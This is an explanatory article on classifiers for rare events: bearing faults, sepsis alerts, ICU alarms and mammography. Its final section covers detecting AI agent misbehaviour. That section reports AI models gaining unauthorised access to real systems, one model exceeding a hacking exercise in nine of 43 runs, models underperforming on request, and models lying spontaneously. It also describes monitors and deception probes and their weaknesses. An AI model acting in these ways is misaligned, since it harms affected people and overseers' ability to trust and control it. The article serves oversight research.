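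The team wore bearings out by running 108 of them under a heavy load with thin oil that lubricated them poorly. Eighteen developed damage, about 70% of it from fatigue, and the team used 14 of those bearings for its recordings. Eight of the 14 had damage in more than one place. Lessmeier and colleagues call this damage "real", and it is more realistic than a drilled hole. But it came from a machine designed to wear bearings out quickly, and one bearing ran for only 15 hours. The damage also covers only two of the six main kinds in the international standard for bearing damage.

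### The Paderborn experiment

The team mounted the 12 machined bearings, the 14 worn ones and six healthy ones one at a time in a small electric drive and made 4-second recordings of vibration and motor current. Seven learning algorithms, and a majority vote among them, then classified each recording as showing a healthy bearing, outer-ring damage or inner-ring damage.

In the first test, the algorithms learned from one healthy bearing and six that had been damaged in a workshop, and the test set contained a different healthy bearing and ten worn ones. In the second test, the training and test sets both contained healthy and worn bearings, but no bearing appeared in both sets. The table shows the best method for each signal.

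| Signal | Damage in training | Accuracy | Damaged, labelled healthy | Healthy, labelled damaged | Wrong ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | Machined | 75.0% | 0 of 200 | 0 of 20 | 55 of 200 |
| Motor current | Machined | 60.9% | 4 of 200 | 0 of 20 | 82 of 200 |
| Vibration | Worn | 98.3% | 0 of 800 | 0 of 400 | 20 of 800 |
| Motor current | Worn | 93.3% | 0 of 800 | 0 of 400 | 80 of 800 |

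Lessmeier and colleagues concluded that machined damage is apparently not enough to train a practical system. Many researchers still use it. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026), for example, uses only the machined and healthy bearings from the Paderborn collection.

The accuracy figures combine two tasks: detecting that a bearing is damaged and diagnosing which ring has the damage. Almost all the errors were in diagnosis. With vibration data, the classifier trained on machined damage labelled every worn bearing as damaged, but put 55 of the 100 outer-ring recordings in the inner-ring class. With motor-current data, it missed the damage in four recordings and chose the wrong ring in 82.

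For a safety alarm, detecting damage matters more than identifying the damaged ring, because a crew that replaces the whole bearing will remove the damaged part either way. Machined damage was much better training data for detection than staged falls, which left several fall detectors missing most real falls. Perhaps any damage changes how a bearing vibrates, while telling the rings apart depends on details that a drill does not reproduce.

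### How much the experiment can show

The evidence on detection is weaker than the number of test recordings, 220, suggests. All 20 healthy recordings in the first test came from one bearing, K001. A classifier that wrongly flagged half of all healthy bearings would have an even chance of classifying K001 correctly. The ten damaged bearings are somewhat better evidence, but a classifier that missed a quarter of damaged bearings would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten.

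The second test still had only five healthy bearings. If a factory checked 1,000 healthy bearings once a day, a false positive rate of 1% would mean ten false alarms a day. Five bearings are too few to tell whether the rate is 1% or 10%.

There are also reasons to doubt that the type of damage explains the whole difference between 75.0% and 98.3%:

- The first test used one healthy bearing for training and the second used three. The number of damaged training bearings was the same, at three for each ring.
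- One of the ten worn bearings in the first test was replaced by another in the second.
- The team reported the best of eight methods after seeing the test results. With motor current and machined damage, three of the eight scored 45.5%, exactly the score for labelling every recording as inner-ring damage.

The 98.3% figure is uncertain because Vieira and colleagues, who also kept training and test bearings separate, could not reproduce it. If the true figure is lower, machined damage reduced accuracy by less than the original comparison suggests.

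A newer benchmark, *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, 2026), fixes part of this problem by repeating the test from machined to worn damage with five healthy bearings for training. But K001 is again the only healthy bearing in the test set, so the benchmark can't provide a useful estimate of false alarms either.

#### Bearings with two faults

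A classifier that must choose one label cannot fully describe a bearing with damage to both rings. When Lessmeier and colleagues added three such bearings, accuracy fell to about 92% with vibration data and 86% with motor current data, although the majority vote still never labelled a damaged bearing as healthy.

Vieira and colleagues recommend using a separate yes-or-no detector for each fault and raising an alarm if any detects a fault. They tested this on 33 bearings from Hanoi University of Science and Technology, 14 of which had two faults. When the training data contained only single faults, an ordinary classifier labelled the double faults as single faults or as healthy. The separate detectors could report both faults, and their average area under the ROC curve fell only from about 0.80 when trained on both single and double faults to about 0.75 when trained on single faults alone.

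Separate detectors also allow a different threshold for each fault, so a developer can accept more false alarms for the most dangerous ones.

### Recognising the bearing instead of the fault

Data leakage occurs when a model can use information in a test that would not help it in real use. In bearing studies, this usually happens because recordings of the same bearing appear in both the training and test sets. Small differences in shape and mounting make each bearing vibrate in its own way. If bearing 7 has a damaged inner ring in every recording, a model can learn to recognise bearing 7 and classify its test recordings correctly without learning what inner-ring damage looks like.

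Vieira and colleagues demonstrate this with invented data on 48 bearings, half of them damaged. Three measurements depend weakly on damage, and 48 others each identify one bearing strongly. On a new bearing, the best possible rule averages the three useful measurements and is correct with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)\approx 90.3\%,$$

where 1.5 is the average difference that damage makes to each measurement, in units of the random noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the test bearings were also in the training data, logistic regression scored above this limit, which is possible only because it recognised individual bearings. A small decision tree scored lower on that test. On new bearings, however, the tree did better once there were at least four bearings in the training data, so the leaky test favoured the wrong model.

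#### Keeping the model fixed

Earlier researchers had found large drops in accuracy when they put different bearings in the training and test sets. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) describes one study in which accuracy fell from 95% to 53%. That study used the most popular dataset, from Case Western Reserve University, where technicians made the damage by spark erosion. But moving some bearings into the test set leaves fewer for training, which may make the model itself worse, so a drop in accuracy could come from that as well as from removing leakage.

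Vieira and colleagues avoided this problem by training a neural network once and changing only the test recordings. They used the worn Paderborn bearings, the Case Western bearings and 20 bearings from the University of Ottawa. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, averaged over fault types, for a network that used the raw vibration signal.

| Test recordings | Paderborn | Case Western | Ottawa |
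|---|---|---|---|
| New bearings | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Training bearings, new conditions | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Training bearings, later part of the same recordings | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network was barely better than guessing on Paderborn bearings it had not been trained on. A developer who tested it on later parts of the training recordings would have thought it nearly perfect. Changing the load or speed is a common way to make a test look harder, but it also gave scores far above those for new bearings.

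The Case Western figures probably overstate the effect, because the new bearings also had damage of a different size. In the Ottawa test, the "new conditions" were a more severe stage of the same fault, and only some of the test recordings came from training bearings. The Ottawa team recorded each bearing while it was healthy and at two stages of damage, so recognising the bearing did not reveal whether it was damaged. This may be another reason why the difference was small.

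Changing the network's input to the results of envelope analysis raised its score on new Paderborn bearings from 0.54 to 0.77. This input makes the knocking rates easier to find, so the network is less likely to rely on the peculiarities of each bearing.

#### How common the flaw is

Vieira and colleagues examined 18 papers published in 2025 that trained and tested a model on the same collection. Eight split the recordings at random, nine split them by operating condition such as load or speed, and one did not explain how it split them. None reported a grouped split by bearing. All but one reported results of at least 97%, and five reported 100%. The sample is small, and only ten of the papers were selected at random, all from one journal. Earlier reviews found similar problems. In one, 40 of 41 studies of the Case Western data were open to this bias.

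*Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* is more cautious about the Paderborn data. Of 55 earlier studies, it identifies ten as likely to be affected by data leakage and only six as handling it properly. It is unclear whether the rest are affected.

Some developers believe they have prevented leakage when they have not. In *Rolling Element Bearing Fault Detection and Diagnosis with One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Network*, Pubalan, Jidin and colleagues (2026) trained and tested separately within each of four motor loads and described this as strict separation. This keeps the loads apart, but the same bearing can still appear in both the training and test sets.

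*Experimental Analysis of Multi-Sensor Data for Motor Condition Monitoring* (Medapati, 2026) used an unusually long record, covering four years and 57 motor speeds on an ABB test bench. The best network distinguished damaged from healthy bearings with 99.81% accuracy at speeds it had not been trained on. But the data came from only three motors, one healthy and two with different amounts of metal dust in a bearing, so a network that had only learned to recognise each motor could have scored just as well. It would help to test the network on another healthy motor and another damaged one, neither used in training, but more years of recording the same three motors would not solve the problem.

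### More recordings or more bearings

The number of different bearings in the training data appears to matter much more than the number of recordings. Vieira and colleagues trained networks on one, two, three or four Ottawa bearings per fault type, while keeping the total number of training examples about the same. The average score on new bearings rose with the number of training bearings. They found the same trend in the other three collections.

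A comparison between collections also supports this. The Paderborn network learned from 880 recordings of 11 bearings, and the best version scored 0.80 on new ones. The Ottawa network learned from 36 recordings, which covered 12 bearings in three states each, and scored 0.93. Other differences may have contributed, since the Ottawa bearings all ran at one speed and load. The Paderborn network was not too simple to learn the task, since it scored almost perfectly on its training data.

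Machine-fault data can suffer from absolute scarcity even when there are many recordings, because twenty recordings of one damaged bearing are closer to one example than to twenty. Larger neural networks do not necessarily help. On the Case Western and Hanoi data, a random forest, which combines many decision trees, did better than the neural network when both were tested on new bearings.

Even with a score of 0.80, the Paderborn network made many errors. With its threshold set to catch 90% of outer-ring faults, it also flagged 60% of recordings without one. This shows how poorly it distinguished outer-ring from inner-ring damage, even after training on worn bearings. The 60% is not the false alarm rate for healthy machines, because half the bearings in that comparison had inner-ring damage.

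### Results closer to real use

Factories seldom record which bearing produced which signal, because they organise their data by sensor. Vieira and colleagues suggest keeping all data from one sensor in the same set. Keeping groups of nearby sensors together is safer, since a sensor can also pick up vibration from a neighbouring bearing. A developer who plans to install the detector on new machines should split the data by machine, which is a harder test because machines differ in more ways than bearings do.

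Some results from equipment in use are encouraging. The Scania competition used data from working trucks, and its winning entry missed few faults but led to many needless checks. Medapati cites an ABB report that ABB's own monitoring service saved a cement plant up to $210,000. A saving that large suggests that the service found at least one important fault, but it doesn't show how many faults the service missed or how often it raised a false alarm.

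Bearings run to failure on a test rig provide more detailed evidence. *Early Fault Detection in Rotating Machinery via Multivariate Autoencoder-Based Indicator Fusion* (Jamil, Sudhakaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an anomaly detector trained only on the healthy early days of each bearing's run. In two past tests, it would have raised an alarm about 54 and 31 hours before the rig's usual vibration limit stopped the machine. The team then used it during live tests and stopped the rig when it detected a fault. Because the detector compares each bearing with its own earlier behaviour, differences between bearings matter much less. The usual limit was fairly easy to beat, however, because the operators had set it high enough to ensure visible damage. The analysis also covers only four runs, too few to estimate how often the detector would give a false alarm on a machine that runs for years.

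## Hospital alarms: uncertain labels, late warnings and ignored alerts

Hospitals record thousands of real emergencies, so developers of medical alarms need artificial events less than developers of fall detectors or bearing monitors do. Their alarms still have serious problems, which researchers have studied most closely for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages organs. One in three people who die in American hospitals has sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, and early treatment saves lives.

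Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient-record software, sells a model that gives hospital patients a sepsis score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. The first version, released in 2018, was a logistic regression. The second, released in 2022, combines many decision trees, and each hospital system adjusts it using data from its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

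### Which patients had sepsis?

Even an expert with the full record may be unsure whether a patient had sepsis, whereas a carer can see whether someone has fallen. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* warns that retrospective labels are hard to define and replicate poorly. Researchers therefore use rules that a computer can apply to the record.

The most common rule in research, Sepsis-3, requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ dysfunction. An infection counts as suspected if clinicians ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid to look for bacteria and gave antibiotics at around the same time. The American government judges hospitals by another rule, SEP-1, which requires signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. For public health statistics, it uses a third, the Adult Sepsis Event, which requires a longer course of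 antibiotics.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied all three rules to 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. They compared the resulting labels with scores from the second version of Epic's sepsis model, which was trained on Sepsis-3 labels.

| Definition | Visits with sepsis | ROC area | Precision-recall area |
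|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The patients and the model are the same in every row, so only the definition of sepsis can explain the differences. SEP-1 gives the highest ROC area and Sepsis-3 the highest precision-recall area. Sepsis-3 has an advantage in precision-recall area because more patients meet its definition. But more patients also meet the Adult Sepsis Event definition than meet SEP-1, and its precision-recall area is lower, so the base rate can't fully explain the differences.

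Easy negatives also raise all three ROC areas. Two thirds of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a doctor would most need the model's help, the ROC area fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for Sepsis-3 and from 0.85 to 0.69 for the Adult Sepsis Event.

### How treatment changes the labels

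Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If they never notice a case, it is labelled negative, and a correct alert for it is scored as a false alarm. A model trained on such labels learns to recognise the sepsis that doctors notice, but an alert would help most in the cases they miss.

Successful treatment can also make a good alert look bad. Suppose 100 patients are heading for sepsis and a model flags 80 of them, along with 320 other patients. Its sensitivity is 80% and its precision is 20%. If doctors respond to the alerts and prevent sepsis in 40 of the 80, the record shows only 60 cases, of which the model flagged 40. Its sensitivity then appears to be 67% and its precision 10%. A developer who retrains the model on this record also trains it to classify the 40 patients whose sepsis was prevented as not in danger.

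An alert can also lead to the label that confirms it. A doctor who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution for a patient whose organs are failing for a reason other than infection. That patient then meets the Sepsis-3 definition, and the alert counts as correct. These two effects bias measured performance in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either is in a typical hospital. Dutta and colleagues avoided both by running the model without showing its scores to staff. This doesn't remove the effect of ordinary treatment, which doctors give with or without a model.

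### Alerts that arrive after the doctor

A patient's record also reflects what the staff already suspect. An order for antibiotics is a strong sign of infection, so a model that uses it can appear to predict sepsis when it has only detected a doctor's decision to treat. Researchers call this label leakage. It resembles the leakage in bearing studies, where a network recognised the bearing instead of the fault. However, a grouped split doesn't prevent it, because new patients' records contain similar clues.

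The first version of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor. Karandeep Singh, who was on the team that later tested the model, explained to the University of Michigan that Epic had also taken its labels from billing codes and defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published the first widely noticed independent test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The area under the ROC curve was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model gave alerts in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Its precision was 12%.

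In the same test, only 183 of the alerts were for patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so doctors would have had to look into about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert might have helped. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found even lower sensitivity, 14.7%, in 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

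#### Scoring only the time before treatment

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much of the first version's performance came from scores produced after doctors had acted. They studied 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors ordered antibiotics, fluids, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test they use when they suspect sepsis) before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The team took each patient's highest score up to each of three cut-off times.

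| Scores counted | ROC area | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The first row includes scores from after the onset of sepsis, so it measures how well the model identifies patients who are already seriously ill. In the last row, precision is about equal to the base rate, so choosing patients at random would have worked about as well.

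The method probably exaggerates the drop. A patient with more scores has more chances of a high one. Half the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, and most had a relevant order before that, while half the patients without sepsis stayed more than 86 hours. This difference would help explain how the area could fall below 0.5. Kamran and colleagues also tested their own simple model, which used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no doctors' orders. Its area fell from 0.60 to 0.51. If shorter records lowered the area for Epic's model by the same 0.09, only the remaining 0.06 of its drop would come from its use of doctors' orders.

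Even so, the model gave no useful warning before treatment at this hospital. The comparison changes only the explanation, from mostly leakage to both leakage and the difficulty of predicting sepsis from a few hours of data.

#### The second version

Epic's second version does much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems after each had adopted it. The ROC area was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, precision was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

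The improvement also held when the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The ROC area was still between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases the model caught, the median alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system.

Dutta and colleagues concluded similarly from their silent test that performance did not fall significantly before treatment. This is true for antibiotics and cultures, but in their figures the ROC area for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped counting at the first lactate test. That drop matters because a lactate test was the first sign of suspicion in 47% of Kamran and colleagues' cases. But the precision-recall area rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut-off, which suggests that the restriction also changed the mix of patients in the test. The second version still uses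 records of medicines, procedures and nursing assessments, so it may pick up some of what the staff suspect.

The 60% sensitivity is also too high. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed Epic's advice and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model's early scores are unreliable without one. This removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower sensitivity to 54% in one health system and 42% in another.

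A few hours' warning may still be too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real sepsis cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the Massachusetts test, the median alert came 3.4 hours before onset, at a threshold that caught 82% of cases. Clinicians probably suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case in a sepsis survey than when working on a busy ward, so the true gap may be smaller. But a model trained to predict the official onset is predicting a time by which many doctors would already want treatment to have started.

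#### One alert per patient or one every 15 minutes

The precision of 13% to 26% counts each patient once, however many high scores that patient receives. But nurses and doctors need to know how likely a patient with a high score now is to develop sepsis soon. In the four health systems, only 3% to 5% of high scores came within the 12 hours before sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found the same contrast, with a precision of 14.5% per patient and 4% per prediction. The area under the ROC curve was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

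A hospital can block further alerts for the same patient for a set period, such as eight hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues estimated that this would greatly reduce the number of alerts without making each remaining alert more likely to be right. Hospitals also can't copy each other's settings, because the alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 in one health system and 37 in another.

#### Do the alerts save lives?

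Few studies have measured what sepsis alerts do for patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies and found only three that did. One was a trial in Thailand that randomly assigned groups of patients. In that trial, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when alerts were used, compared with about 60% when they were not.

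The evidence on deaths is weaker. The largest study covered 590,000 hospital visits and a different model, TREWS. Patients whose doctors acted on an alert within three hours had a death rate 3.3 percentage points lower than patients whose alerts went unanswered, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025). But *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) notes that doctors may respond faster to patients who are more obviously ill, or on shifts with more staff, and that both affect survival. The same review describes a before-and-after study of another model, which found a 17% relative reduction in deaths after adjusting for changes in patients and season. Neither study was randomised. Some sepsis alerts probably speed up treatment, but how many lives this saves is unknown.

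### Alarm fatigue

Most of the evidence on alarm fatigue, in which staff gradually become less responsive to frequent alarms, comes from intensive care. Monitors there track heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen, and sound an alarm when a measurement crosses a limit.

*Robust parameter extraction for decision support using multimodal intensive care data* describes an early count of 2,942 alarms in 298 hours of monitoring, or about ten an hour. Of these, 86% were false, 6% were true but irrelevant to the patient's care, and 8% were true and relevant. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted 426 alarms in 40 hours on a heart unit. Nearly half came from pumps, ventilators and other equipment instead of the patient monitors.

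Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) made a much larger count in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, storing every monitor alarm for 461 adults in intensive care. Nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false, as *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction* reports. The precision of 11% is close to that of Epic's first sepsis model.

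Reviews often put the share of useless alarms at 85% to 99%. This range is hard to interpret because some reviews, such as *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* (2020), combine false alarms with true ones that need no action. A better algorithm could remove the false alarms, but preventing the unneeded true ones requires changing the alarm limit or removing the alarm. The same review gives figures of 150 to 400 alarms per patient and 35% of an intensive-care nurse's working time spent responding to them.

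Manufacturers deliberately accept low specificity, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*. This makes sense for a single monitor, because missing a cardiac arrest is far worse than sounding a false alarm. But a nurse is often responsible for several patients whose devices sound at once, and has to choose which alarm to answer first, as *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (2026) describes. Even if each manufacturer sets a reasonable threshold for its own device, the combined alarms can therefore make a real one easy to miss.

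There is better evidence for the number of false alarms than for their effect on patients. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that nurses ignore alarms or turn them off inappropriately, and that the US Food and Drug Administration and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, have attributed deaths to alarm fatigue. However, *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that nobody has established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue, and that there is no agreed way to measure fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 German nurses and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the survey was small and compared days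 worked rather than alarms heard.

Alarm fatigue is plausible and probably dangerous, but nobody yet knows how many false alarms it takes to delay the response to a real one. A hospital that wanted to account for this effect when choosing a threshold would have to guess its size.

### Filtering false heart alarms

In 2015, PhysioNet, which publishes medical recordings for researchers, ran a competition to silence false heart alarms without silencing real ones (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015, *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*). The organisers collected 1,250 alarms from four hospitals and three manufacturers. Each alarm was for one of five life-threatening rhythms, such as asystole, in which the heart shows no beat for at least four seconds. Entrants received the five minutes of heart and pulse signals before each alarm and had to decide whether it was real.

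The labelling was unusually careful. At least two experts reviewed each alarm, and the organisers kept it only if a two-thirds majority agreed. No patient appeared in both the 750 training recordings and the 500 hidden test recordings. But dropping the alarms on which experts disagreed probably made the test easier than classifying alarms on a real ward. The data also contained no arrhythmias that the monitors had missed, so a perfect score would not mean that every dangerous rhythm had triggered an alarm.

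Let $TP$ be the number of real alarms kept, $TN$ the false alarms silenced, $FP$ the false alarms kept and $FN$ the real alarms silenced. The score was

$$\text{Score}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+5\,FN}.$$

Because of the factor of 5, silencing a real alarm lowers the score more than keeping a false one, but not always five times as much. Keeping one more false alarm lowers the numerator by one. Silencing one more real alarm also lowers the numerator by one, and it raises the denominator by four. For a program that already scores $S$, silencing a real alarm therefore lowers the score about $1+4S$ times as much as keeping a false one, which is 5 times for a nearly perfect program and 3 times for one that scores 0.5.

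The best entry scored 0.81. It silenced 88% of the false alarms but also 8% of the real ones, according to *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*. In a second event, programs could use another 30 seconds of signal after the alarm. The best entry in that event scored 0.85 and silenced 80% of the false alarms but only 1% of the real ones.

At the winning score of 0.81, silencing a real alarm lowers the score only about four times as much as keeping a false one. That ratio seems far too low for a stopped heart, given that Scania used a ratio of 50 for a truck's air system. If 11% of alarms are real, as in Drew and colleagues' count, the winner of the first event would silence about 87 false alarms for every real alarm it silenced. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much false alarms delay the response to other patients, which nobody has measured. With the extra 30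 seconds, the figure would be more than 600 to one, but a patient in cardiac arrest would wait half a minute longer for help.

*Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* (2019) beat the earlier published results on the hidden test by adjusting the penalty for a miss during training.

### Mammography, where a classifier helped

Breast cancer screening shows that a classifier can help with a rare and dangerous condition. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two kinds of screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them find suspicious areas.

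Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the higher detection rate did not bring more false alarms. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

The cancers that screening missed are called interval cancers, because doctors diagnose them in the interval before the next screening or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This 12% difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial established that AI was not substantially worse.

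The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, but that the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the groups were randomly assigned, most of the roughly 80 extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, particularly as the gain in sensitivity was in invasive cancers, but some might never have caused harm.

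Rarity does not explain why this classifier performed better than sepsis alerts, because fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, while between 2% and 7% of the hospital patients had sepsis. The trial's figures still imply that about 30% of the women recalled for further tests in the AI group had cancer, which is higher than the precision of the sepsis alerts in any of the four health systems.

Labels are one difference, because a laboratory can confirm a cancer from a tissue sample and follow-up reveals many of those that screening missed, so developers can collect large numbers of confirmed cases. The images also come from a standard procedure, and the woman has usually not begun treatment, so the data contain few signs of a doctor's suspicion that a model could use.

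The timing is also easier, because Swedish women have a mammogram every 18 months to two years, whereas a sepsis model produces about 96 scores per patient per day, each of which could be a false alarm. The mammography system doesn't interrupt anyone, since a radiologist reads the mammogram anyway and can dismiss a false mark in moments. The trial therefore tested radiologists working with a classifier, so its results don't apply to a classifier that raises alarms on its own.

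## Detecting rare misbehaviour in AI models

Companies increasingly use language models as agents that run code, browse the internet and work through long tasks with little supervision. Developers can't yet guarantee that these agents will behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers therefore want a classifier that flags serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving a user or breaking into someone's computer, early enough to stop it.

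The usual monitor is another language model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. It may miss deception that leaves no sign in the text, so researchers have also tried to detect it from the agent's internal activations. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring methods are new and their limits are poorly understood.

### Few confirmed cases

Mildly misleading answers are common, but there are few confirmed cases of serious misbehaviour that nobody asked for. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other sources for cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the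 search found four incidents, all of which the company already knew about.

That is one incident per 120 million transcripts, but in most of them the model probably had no chance to reach a real system. The rate can be far higher when it has that chance. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A classifier could learn less from these nine runs than from nine unrelated incidents, because they all involved one model in one set of tests.

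For some kinds of misbehaviour, there may be no real examples. The law firm CMS reports in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) that, by the end of 2025, AISI had found that models could deliberately do badly on a test when told to, but had no evidence of models trying this unprompted.

### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. The simplest kind is a logistic regression with one weight per activation, trained to give high scores to texts labelled deceptive and low scores to the rest. The activations can come from the last token of an answer or be averaged over all its tokens.

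Probes need little extra computation because the language model has already computed the activations. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that a probe needs about a million times less computation than a language model doing the same job. But a probe has thousands of weights, and a handful of confirmed incidents is far too few to learn them from, so researchers have to produce the positive examples themselves.

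### Lies on request

The easiest method is to tell a model to lie. A second is to give it a role in a story where lying would help. In one widely used scenario, the model plays a trading bot that may trade on an inside tip and then has to explain the trade to its boss. A third method is to train a model to misbehave, for example to give wrong answers to any user called Alice. All three methods produce artificial events, as staged falls do.

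Some of the most encouraging results come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who found that simple probes trained on factual falsehoods could also detect deception in more realistic scenarios, including insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Their logistic regression probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an area under the ROC curve of 0.964 on a set of role-play conversations.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes on a different model. Three scored 1.000 on data like their training data, but the best score any of the five reached on role play was 0.706. One explanation is that larger models represent truth and falsehood more clearly. Another is that each honest answer in the training data was identical to its deceptive counterpart, with only the preceding instructions differing, whereas the answers themselves differed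 in the role-play test. Four of the probes scored above 0.95 on a test built like the training data.

A classifier can also get a perfect score by learning a shortcut. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe that was trained on lies about geography and perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies on all three subjects used the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template, just as a classifier for bearing faults can learn to recognise individual bearings instead of the faults.

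Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the choice of instructions used to create honest and deceptive examples explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. The best single probe improved the area under the ROC curve by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception, with hindsight, improved it by 0.108. Natarajan and colleagues recommend matching probes to specific threats, which makes sense for threats that developers can anticipate but doesn't help with a kind of deception that nobody thought to include.

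### Instructed and spontaneous lies

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared instructed lies with spontaneous ones from the same models. They gave two Llama models (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) scenarios that included an embarrassing fact, such as a failed security check, and a question from someone who ought to know about it. Only some of the prompts included an instruction to deceive.

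The probes had ROC areas of 0.94 and 0.98 across all lies. However, 91% of the smaller model's lies and 96% of the larger model's were instructed, so a probe could score well without detecting any spontaneous ones. The team therefore tested the two kinds separately, comparing each lie with a truthful answer in the same scenario. Instructed lies scored higher than the truthful answer in 90% to 100% of pairs, but spontaneous lies did so in only 53% to 72%, depending on the model and the training data. Chance would give 50%. At the threshold the team used, the probes flagged 9% of the smaller model's spontaneous lies and 2% of the larger model's.

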